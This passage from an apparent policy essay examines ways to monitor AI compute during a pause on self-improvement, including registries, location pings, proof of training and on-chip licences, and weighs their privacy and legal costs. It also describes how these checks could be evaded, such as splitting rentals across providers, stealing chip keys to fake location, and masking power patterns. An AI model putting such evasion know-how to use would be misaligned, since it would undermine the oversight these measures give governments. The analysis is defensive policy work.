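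A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), overseas data centres now need an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. (A chip's score is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800.) To comply, a data centre has to know where each large customer is headquartered and add up how much computing power that customer rents.

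Nvidia has gone further than the rule. Faisal reports that before it allocates any chips to neoclouds, which are companies that buy its chips and rent them out, it now wants a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs. Nvidia hasn't published these requirements and declined to comment on them. If the report is right, a private company with its own products to sell is learning who rents AI chips around the world and how many they want. A government collecting the same information would at least be subject to public-records laws and courts.

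A developer could evade a threshold by renting 100 chips from each of ten providers. To catch this, somebody would have to combine the providers' customer lists, which would create a central record of who rents computing power. Only two of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include customer checks, perhaps because most of the others would have the chips themselves inspected.

These checks don't apply to home computers, but they do apply when the owner of one rents more powerful hardware. If they covered only rentals above several hundred chips, nobody would need to identify a student who rents one A100 for an evening. A pause on self-improvement might also require checks on people who rent AI models, since a rented agent can do much of the research. AI companies can already read what their customers ask, including questions about illnesses and marriages, and a strict identity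 rule would attach a verified name to those questions.

### Chip registries and location checks

A registry records each chip's serial number, owner and site, and every later sale. None of this is technically new. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of about thirty measures and gave the top grade to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. Seven of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose plan is the eighth, propose a global compute registry.

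A registry only records where a chip is supposed to be. A server can check this remotely by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four thousandths of a second must be within 400 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, couldn't answer in less than 45 thousandths. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up.

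The obvious way to cheat is to steal the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and put it in another device near the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem, because the chip could then be anywhere. The method is imprecise, which helps privacy. TechSpot quotes a former engineer who expected it to identify the country, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

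Barnett and colleagues gave location checks built into hardware their lowest grade in July 2025, but a software version is already in use. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool estimates chips' locations from signal delays and data about the server, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is probably well under 1% of the world's AI chips.

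Congress may soon make a check of this kind compulsory. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to stop smuggling to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December leaders in both houses had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The final text had not yet come out.

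Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the department could choose among inspections, location messages and other methods, and would have up to a year to impose them. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can return the chips to their racks that morning. The objection is fair, and the department could address it by choosing surprise visits.

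The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already run on H100s and that chips already transmit their temperature and power use.

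An inspector enforcing a pause would learn little from the Act, since it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. It also doesn't cover home users. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that explicitly excludes consumer hardware and postpones more invasive measures, such as collecting data on how chips perform, until after a feasibility study.

Nothing technical would stop a legislature from extending the same system to gaming cards. Shops would have to record each buyer's name and address, and owners would have to report private sales. A card that answered location messages would also reveal when its owner was at the computer. Even if the timing located the card only to within 20 miles, the message would carry an internet address, from which an internet provider can usually identify the household. If the owner took a laptop on holiday, its messages would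 also reveal the trip.

### Power draw and network traffic

A registry doesn't show what a chip is doing, but inspectors could infer some of this from outside the machine, without reading any code or data. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate and then all exchange results, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm for weeks. The power draw of a cluster that answers customers' requests follows demand, which is usually lower at night.

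Training a model and serving customers differ even more in network traffic. When a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model across two sites in the ordinary way, each site sends the other about 140 gigabytes of corrections after every step, at two bytes per parameter. A site that generates 100,000 fragments of text a second for customers sends out only about 0.4 megabytes a second. If its connection could carry no more than that, sending the corrections from one training step would take about four days.

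*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes physically limiting the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else. The chips could still run models that answer questions, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not any code.

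The limit works much better against large runs than small ones. A group of 128 H100s would need about 124 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but only three months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's absolute limit. Developers can also exchange results less often, as people who train models over the internet already do. Monitoring based on power readings alone is easier to evade, because an owner can run meaningless calculations to disguise the rhythm. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult when a government is trying to cheat, but they think it could work if inspectors first had temporary access to the code to learn what honest training looks like on the same machines.

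A more basic problem for detecting self-improvement is that, from outside, an AI agent designing experiments looks just like one answering customers, and so does much of reinforcement learning. Classification could show that a data centre wasn't training a large model, but not that its models weren't doing research.

Electricity companies already hold similar data about homes, because many smart meters record consumption every half-hour or more often. A top gaming card draws up to 575 watts, whether it is training a model or running a game. A card that ran at full power for three weeks would stand out, but its owner might be mining cryptocurrency or rendering a film. The readings also show when a family gets up and when it is away, so utilities that shared them would reveal a lot about domestic life while providing only weak evidence about AI. Network limits wouldn't help, since a person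 with one card has no other machines to connect.

### Proof of training

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check what a cluster has trained while keeping the model secret. It relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one number in the file changes the whole hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A company that hands over a file's hash therefore commits itself to the file's contents without revealing them.

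In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's parameters in the chip's memory and stores its hash. The company keeps the full record of each training run, including the data, code, settings and saved versions of the model. Later, an inspector picks some chips at random and reads their hashes. For each hash, the company has to produce a declared run that includes the matching snapshot. If it can't, the chip was doing something the company hadn't declared.

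The company might still have lied about how it got from one snapshot to the next, for instance to hide a forbidden training method. So the verifier picks two consecutive snapshots at random, repeats the training from the first with the declared data and code, and checks that the result matches the second. The check has to allow for small differences, because chips don't always round numbers in the same order.

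Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the company has falsified 100 of them. A verifier who repeats 30 segments has a 96% chance of finding a false one. If the company has falsified ten, the chance is 26%. For a run the size of Grok 4's, repeating 30 segments would take 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, or about 17 days on 10,000 H100s. Spot checks on the largest runs would therefore need a substantial data centre of their own.

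What a verifier learns from rerunning a segment of a run depends on who owns the data centre where the rerun takes place. The rerun requires the actual model, data and code, so officials who did it on their own machines could see everything. The usual solution is to use a site that both sides trust and that releases only whether the segment matched. The inspector then learns how large the run was and whether it followed the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists building such sites among the tasks still to do, along with learning to detect data and code designed to fool a partial rerun.

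Even a perfect proof would leave out much of what inspectors need to know to enforce a pause on self-improvement. It would show which method produced a model but not whether a person or an AI system thought of the method. When a chip is only running a finished model, the parameters don't change, so the log shows the same hash repeatedly. An inspector could tell which model was running but not what it was working on.

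Shavit meant the scheme for specialised chips in data centres and deliberately excluded consumer devices. Extending it to home computers would require new software in every graphics card, and hobbyists would have to keep complete records of anything they trained, including the training data. Someone who fine-tuned a small model on their own diary, for example, would have to be ready to produce the diary as part of those records.

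### Licences and limits built into chips

A chip can also enforce a rule by itself. With an offline licence, the regulator signs a digital permit for one chip and a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops or slows when the allowance runs out. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, and its owner doesn't have to reveal what it is running. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose combining these licences with fixed caps on operations and with chips that can connect only to an approved set of others, so that nobody could assemble them into a larger cluster. According to Reuters, Foster has planned legislation that would similarly prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

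Licensing reveals less than customer checks do, since the authority needs only the chip's number and its owner's name, unless it also asks what the chip is for. But owners would lose control of their chips, because a regulator could disable those of a company or a university laboratory without visiting it, by refusing to renew a licence.

A high enough cap would hardly affect home users. At the cap of 10²¹ operations a month that Barnett uses as an example, a gaming card that sustained 8×10¹³ operations a second, day and night, would use about a fifth of its allowance. Its owner would never need a licence, and nobody would need to collect any data. But someone could exceed the cap by buying fifty such cards, and to prevent that the authority would still need the registry to know who owned each card.

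Nvidia has already tried a limit on consumer cards. In 2021 it sold its RTX 3060 with a feature that recognised the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut their speed by about half, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. The card did this without reporting anything. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by the following year miners could bypass it completely. AI training would be harder to recognise than Ethereum mining, which was one fixed, well-known calculation, because training uses much the same arithmetic as AI features in games and its methods keep changing.

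Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based monitoring their lowest grade for readiness, meaning it had no working prototypes or important parts of the design were still missing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version, a secure processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work the owner had declared, and the case would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. They thought engineers could design and test this in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, though few people would want such a device in a family computer.

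### Software that inspects personal computers

The remaining method is to install software that monitors what a computer runs. It might search for known AI programs and model files, record how long the graphics card works at full power, and report anything suspicious. Barnett and colleagues grade a narrow version, in which officials monitor AI researchers' computers, as moderately ready. They give the lowest grade to mandatory monitoring of some consumer hardware, and warn that software controls may be easier to get round than other kinds.

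Apple's plan to scan photos shows how such software could limit what it reveals about users. In 2021 the company announced that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to Apple's storage service, by comparing their hashes with those of known images of child abuse. Apple's staff would have looked at an account only after about 30 matches. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing program and made harmless images that produced false matches. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

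AI research would be much harder to recognise than the images Apple looked for. Apple had a fixed list of forbidden images and used a kind of hash that survives small edits. Nobody can list discoveries that haven't been made yet, and fine-tuning a model changes its parameters, so an ordinary hash would no longer match. Inspection software would have to read the code and judge what it was for, or send it to somebody who could. An AI system might do the judging on the machine and report only a verdict, but Barnett and colleagues put automated auditors in their lowest category too. The auditor would also have to read everything on the computer, including letters and medical records, to know what to ignore.

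The owner of a home computer can usually install another operating system or disconnect the machine from the network. To prevent this, manufacturers would have to restrict computers to approved software, as they do with games consoles. People with nothing to do with AI could then no longer freely write and run their own programs, and a determined violator could still buy an old, unlocked machine.

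Barnett and colleagues hope governments can exempt consumer computers, but they warn that regulating dangerous AI after its release would take "much more invasive measures".

### How well the privacy protections work

Engineers have three main ways to let an inspector check whether a rule is being followed without seeing the material: secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, and trusted sites that release only a yes or no. Secure hardware is the most developed. Nvidia's H100 can keep data encrypted while processing it and sign a statement of which software is running. Companies already use such features to protect their data from the cloud providers whose machines they rent.

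Under a pause, the suspect might own the machine, which makes its built-in checks much harder to secure. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server, they extracted keys from the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors, which also let them undermine the protection on Nvidia's chips. A government hiding a project could spend more. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure AI chips before relying on built-in checks.

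A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation followed certain rules. Anyone can check it without seeing the inputs or trusting the hardware. A company could in principle prove that it had trained a model on permitted data while keeping both the model and the data private, but producing the proof is very slow. Kaizen, the best known system for proving training, took 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove. Frontier models have at least ten thousand times as many parameters, so this won't be a practical way to check them unless the method improves enormously.

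Inspectors could also be limited to yes-or-no answers. At a trusted site, sealed machines could compare a company's declared work with records from its chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that would copy the data passing between chips and keep the copies for confidential analysis. Both sides would vet the devices beforehand. The questions would need just as much vetting, because an inspector who could ask anything could gradually work out a company's secrets. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

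Most of these methods are still being designed. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology, and the researchers expect that cheaters could evade these until much more research is done. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which governments could use with little preparation but which protect privacy less.

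The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid monitoring smaller users. Its protections would also be hard to scale down. One sealed room, one set of taps and one team of inspectors can cover a site with 10,000 chips, but the same chips spread across 10,000 homes would need 10,000 sealed boxes and many visits. Most home machines also lack the secure parts, and people keep their graphics cards for years, so a rule for new cards would take a long time to cover most of them. If governments tried to monitor homes soon, they would have to use the methods that reveal the most about users.

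### The monitoring system as a target

Other people would want the records and controls this monitoring would produce. Thieves could use a registry of AI chips to find hardware worth $30,000 apiece, and a hostile government could use it to choose which buildings to sabotage. Competitors could learn from customer lists who was planning a large project.

American phone companies have to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. In 2024 investigators found that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into several of those companies and reached the systems that handle the wiretaps. The hackers may have been able to see whom the police were watching. A service that tracks the location of chips would attract hackers for the same reason, and a channel that could shut the chips down would attract them even more, which is partly why Nvidia objects to kill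 switches.

Accidents can do as much damage as attacks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software with deep access to its customers' computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and appointments. Compulsory inspection software would need similar access to far more machines.

Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of a monitoring system to shut down chips. The draft Chip Security Act that CSIS describes would bar features that weaken a chip's security or disable the chip without due process. Collecting less data is safer still, because data that was never collected, such as a list of gamers, can't be stolen.

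| Method | Data collected | People affected | Smallest scale covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by developers and cluster owners | Size of training runs, location and power of clusters, safety results | At most 15 companies under the 2024 proposal | 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 100,000 H100s, under that proposal |
| Know-your-customer rules | Identity, payment details, amount of compute rented | Customers of cloud companies | One rented chip in principle; about 760 H100s under the November 2026 rule |
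| Registries and location checks | Owner, site and sales of each chip; times at which it answers | Companies that own AI chips; every buyer if the rule covered gaming cards | One chip |
| Power draw and network traffic | Electricity use and volume of data over time | Data-centre operators; whole households if utilities shared meter readings | A cluster of linked chips; unreliable for one machine |
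| Proof of training | Hashes of snapshots; the model, data and code inside a trusted site | AI developers | One data-centre chip with the right software |
| On-chip licences and limits | Chip number, owner and permitted use | Owners of chips with the feature | One newly made or refitted chip |
| Inspection software on personal devices | Programs, files and patterns of use | Everyone whose computer has to run it | One home computer |

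## What searches of private computing the law allows, and what they cost the innocent

Several of these monitoring methods would be illegal in the United States without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so a court hearing a challenge decides whether officials carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. Officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding a fair probability that the evidence is in the place they want to search. The Sanders-Casar and Khanna bills would both create criminal penalties, so inspectors looking for hidden computers under either bill would often need warrants.

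### Heat from a house

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so inspectors might look for hidden computers with a thermal camera. In January 1992, federal agents used one from a car to check whether Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon. The garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house, and an agent concluded that Kyllo was using grow lamps. The agents used the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's utility bills to get a warrant, and they found more than 100 plants.

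In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that scanning a home with a thermal imager was a search. The government argued that the imager measured only heat on the outside of the building and revealed nothing intimate. The majority replied that in a home "all details are intimate details". Police need a warrant to use a device "not in general public use" to learn something about a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

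A scan of houses for hot graphics cards would almost certainly be a search under this rule. The rule may weaken as thermal cameras become common, since one that plugs into a phone now costs only a few hundred dollars. Businesses have less protection. The Court had earlier let the government photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air with a precision camera, and in *Kyllo* it noted that the plant was not next to a private home. So officials can probably search satellite images of commercial buildings for cooling towers without a warrant.

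### Records that companies hold

Inspectors could learn more from the records of cloud providers, chip sellers and utilities than from pointing cameras at buildings. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dialled, because they had voluntarily given this information to a company. If this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, covered everything a company holds, officials could collect all of a cloud provider's records without a warrant.

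The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained seven days of a suspect's phone-location records from a phone company without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search because the records gave a detailed account of his movements and nobody can easily live without a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the protection to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police got a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of those, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. In June 2026 the Court held that obtaining even two hours of location data was a search. It rejected the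 government's argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by turning on a Google feature. But it left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so it is still unclear when police may demand data about everybody near a crime to find a suspect.

These rulings would protect some computing records better than others. Officials would probably need a warrant to see a gaming laptop's replies to location messages, because those would reveal its owner's movements, while a chip in a data-centre rack reveals nobody's. A cloud customer's name and payments look much like bank records. In 1974 the Court upheld a law that makes banks keep records and report large transactions, and that ruling is a good precedent for know-your-customer rules.

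What the customer runs is more private. The majority in *Chatrie* compared location histories to emails, documents and photos, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. The same seems true of code in a cloud account and questions put to an AI model. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, would have asked whether the records were among Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects", the amendment's words. Code a customer wrote would easily pass that test. A demand for the names and files of everyone who rented more than 100 chips last month would raise the question about warrants that the Court left open.

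### Electricity records

Courts have considered whether officials may study electricity use to find out what people are doing at home. The city of Naperville, Illinois, which owns the local electricity company, replaced residents' meters with smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. It kept the data for up to three years and didn't let anyone opt out. A group of residents sued.

The Seventh Circuit held in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) that collecting smart-meter data was a search. Appliances draw power in distinctive patterns, so an analyst can work out when people sleep, eat and go out. The judges thought the data could reveal grow lamps more reliably than the scan of Kyllo's house. They rejected the city's argument that customers had agreed to share the data by buying electricity, because "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice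 at all".

Naperville still won, because the court found the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. A programme that screened meter readings for illegal AI training would have a law-enforcement purpose, so it could not rely on the same reasoning.

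Monthly totals may have less protection. In 2011 another federal appeals court allowed police to get ordinary meter readings from a utility without a warrant. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents, drawing 100 kilowatts, would use about 73,000 kilowatt-hours a month, as much as 80 typical American homes. That would be obvious on a residential bill. A single gaming card running day and night would use about 420 kilowatt-hours, nearly half a typical home's use, and a new electric car might add a similar amount.

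Police in Sacramento used electricity records much as an AI inspector might. For more than ten years they worked with the public utility to find customers whose power use suggested they were growing cannabis. According to EFF, the digital-rights group that represented the people who sued, police had the utility search the records of all 650,000 customers several times a year. The utility gave police more than 33,000 tips.

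Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) stopped this in January. The utility had relied on an exception for ongoing investigations, and had printed the words "ongoing investigation" on the form that police filled in. The judge found that regular requests for whole zip codes broke a state privacy law, and ordered the utility to stop supplying such data unless there was a real investigation. But she rejected the residents' claim under the California Constitution and all their claims against the city and its police chief. The residents therefore won only under a statute, which legislators who wanted to find AI clusters could amend to add an exception. Residents would then have to challenge that exception on constitutional grounds.

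One of the people who won, Alfonso Nguyen, had never grown cannabis. Nguyen (2025) explained under oath why his home used so much electricity, in *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*. A spinal injury prevents his body from regulating its temperature, so he has to heat or cool the house almost constantly, and he also charges an electric wheelchair. In May 2020 two sheriff's deputies came to his gate, told him the utility had reported high consumption, and accused him of growing cannabis. He refused to let them in without a warrant. One deputy put a hand over his holstered gun, called Nguyen a liar and threatened to come back and arrest him. A few years earlier, a deputy had pushed him aside, searched the house without a warrant and found nothing.

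### Inspecting regulated businesses

The Fourth Amendment also protects businesses, but the government can inspect some of them without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police making a routine inspection of a junkyard that dismantled cars ran the identification numbers of vehicles and parts through a police computer and found that some were stolen. The owner had not objected to the inspection but later argued that the law allowing it was unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law because junkyards were a closely regulated industry whose owners could expect inspections.

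Proskauer's *Supreme Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* (2015) gives three conditions for inspections of such an industry. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating it, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, for instance by limiting where and when inspectors may look. If these conditions are met, police may carry out the inspection themselves, and what they find can support charges for other crimes.

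In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the exception for closely regulated industries to hotels. A city ordinance let police demand to see a hotel's guest register at any time and arrest an owner who refused. The Court ruled, five to four, that owners must first have a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. In 45 years it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. The Court reasoned that most businesses have to follow some regulations, so adding hotels would let the exception "swallow the rule". Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, thought the decision narrowed the exception even for industries it already covered.

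AI data centres don't have the long history of regulation that liquor sales have. A government enforcing a pause would argue that they pose the "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" that the Court didn't see in hotels. It might win, especially if Congress had licensed the data centres and set out when and how inspectors could visit. If it lost, inspectors could still get an administrative warrant. A judge can issue one without evidence of wrongdoing by the owner if a neutral plan selected the site. An owner's objection might delay an inspection by a few days, during which officials could guard the machines.

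Homes are harder to inspect, but not exempt. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required housing inspectors to get warrants but let judges issue them based on conditions in a whole area. A government might try to use the same reasoning to check every computer in a neighbourhood. Courts would have good reasons to refuse, because a search of someone's files reveals far more than an inspection of the wiring, and breaking a pause could lead to prison. Someone who ran a licensed cluster in a garage would have less protection, because a licence can require the owner to admit inspectors.

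### The precedent of chemical weapons

A treaty can't remove these protections. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the government can't use an international agreement to escape the Bill of Rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and it lets one country demand access to a suspicious site in another, which is called a challenge inspection. Its negotiators therefore added a clause that lets governments take account of their constitutional rules on searches when they grant access.

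Congress set the detailed rules in 1998. The government must first ask the owner's permission, and the owner may refuse for any reason. Officials can then get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection by explaining to a judge why they chose the plant. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Owners can seek damages from the United States if an inspector wrongs them, for example by leaking a trade secret. The president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

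An AI agreement could use the same system, with administrative warrants for declared data centres and probable cause for anywhere else. Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections as one way to locate chips. But a foreign government that suspected a secret American cluster might not want to show its intelligence to an American judge, and the president's veto would let the United States block inspection of the kind of project China would most want to see. No country asked for a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the American compromise would work in a dispute.

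Delay would also matter more when inspecting computers than chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into a challenged site. Chemicals can leave traces that survive a hasty clean-up, but the owner of a cluster could erase its disks in minutes and drive a few servers away in a van. A large cluster would still be there when inspectors got in, but they might not be able to tell what it had been doing.

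### Research and code as speech

A ban on research would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much power to stop publication in advance. That ruling carries less weight now because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide. In 2000, however, another appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code.

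Governments can still regulate protected speech. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas in it. A government could use this distinction to defend a limit on training runs, since the limit would restrict what people do with computers. It would have more trouble defending the draft treaty's ban on publishing or teaching new training methods, which restricts ideas directly.

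The best precedent for such a ban is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit people from training or advising foreign terrorist groups, even on how to settle disputes peacefully. The justices deferred to the government's judgement about national security, but stressed that the law left people free to speak independently of those groups. A lecturer who explains a more efficient AI training method to a class is speaking independently of any such group, so a research ban would need a much broader ruling.

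### Right-to-compute laws

Some opponents of AI regulation want states to protect computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The state may restrict that ability only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A Montana law requiring everyone to register their graphics cards would probably fail that test. A limit on very large clusters might pass, because preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest.

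The act would do little against a national pause, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. If Congress banned a kind of training, that training would also no longer be a lawful purpose. But a state can refuse to help. The Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress couldn't make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. Federal officials who wanted to inspect computers in Montana might therefore have to send their own staff. That would hardly matter for a few data centres, but it would make searching homes much harder.

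### The European approach

European courts mostly ask whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and people don't lose protection just because a company holds their data. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications for six months to two years, partly because it covered people with no connection to crime. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of personal computers, and allowed secret searches only with a judge's approval and evidence of a concrete danger to something as important as human life. Officials might meet that standard for one person suspected of building a dangerous AI system, but not for a scan of every home computer. Regular inspections of large data centres would be much easier to justify.

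### False alarms

Legal limits on searches also protect innocent people from mistakes, which become very common when officials look for something rare. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. Suppose ten of them contain undeclared clusters, and a test based on power use detects 90% of these clusters and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. The test would find nine of the ten clusters but flag about 59,000 innocent owners. Only about one in 6,600 flagged buildings would contain a cluster, which is far below a fair probability.

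A second test of the same quality would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's:

| Tests a building has to fail | Clusters found, out of ten | Innocent owners flagged | Flagged buildings that contain a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 59,000 | 1 in 6,600 |
| Two | 8.1 | 590 | 1 in 74 |
| Three | 7.3 | 6 | More than half |

Each extra test also misses a tenth of the remaining clusters. A thermal scan would be a poor second test after a check of power use, because a bakery or a cryptocurrency mine might well fail both. If half of the wrongly flagged buildings also failed the second test, 29,500 innocent owners would remain under suspicion instead of 590. Records of chip purchases would be a better second test, because a bakery has no reason to buy H100s.

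Inspectors would do even better to start with the purchase records. Suppose they identify 1,000 buildings whose owners may have received unaccounted-for chips, and eight of the ten clusters are in those buildings. The power test would then find about seven clusters and wrongly flag about ten owners. Inspectors would never examine the two clusters outside those buildings, but they would have thousands of times fewer innocent people to investigate.

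Home searches would be far worse, because the same 1% error rate would flag 1.3 million of the roughly 130 million American households. Real error rates could also be higher, since homes use electricity for so many different things. The Sacramento utility's 33,000 tips equal about 5% of its customers, though several tips may have been about the same household, and EFF doesn't report how many led to a cannabis farm. Nguyen's experience suggests that a false alarm can do much more harm than an awkward conversation, and that the same test can flag someone again after they've been cleared.

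### Other uses of surveillance

Officials often find new uses for a surveillance power once they have it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made it easier for police to search a building without telling the owner until afterwards. Supporters argued for the change mainly as a tool against terrorism, though the law didn't limit it to that. In the 2013 fiscal year, 51 of the 11,129 requests for such searches concerned terrorism, and most of the rest concerned drugs.

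Singapore's government promised that its COVID-19 app would be used only for tracing infections. In January 2021 ministers admitted that police could also get the data and had already used it in a murder investigation. Parliament then restricted police use to seven kinds of serious crime. In the United States, a court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a database the government had built by monitoring foreigners abroad. Some searches were for information about protesters, and one covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

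These cases don't show how often misuse happens, because people rarely write about powers that officials use as intended. But many agencies would find computing records useful. Tax officials could use a chip registry to look for undeclared cryptocurrency income, and copyright owners would want inspection software to search for pirated films as well as forbidden training code. *Burger* would make some of this easier, since it lets inspectors act on evidence of unrelated crimes.

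### Self-censorship

People may also change their behaviour when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Visits to these articles, which are legal to read, fell by roughly a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. The suddenness and timing of the drop suggest that fear was partly responsible, though public interest in terrorism may also have been falling for other reasons.

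In a survey that the writers' organisation PEN America published the same year, 16% of 520 American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance, and another 11% had seriously considered doing so. This is weaker evidence, because writers worried about surveillance were probably more likely to reply, and PEN was campaigning against surveillance.

Nobody has measured how monitoring graphics cards would affect people. The effect would probably be strongest among those whose legal work resembles forbidden work. A student might give up on making a medical model cheaper to train instead of asking an agency whether the work was allowed. Safety researchers could be affected too, since some of them train small models to deceive or seek power so that they can study how this happens.

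### How well safeguards have worked

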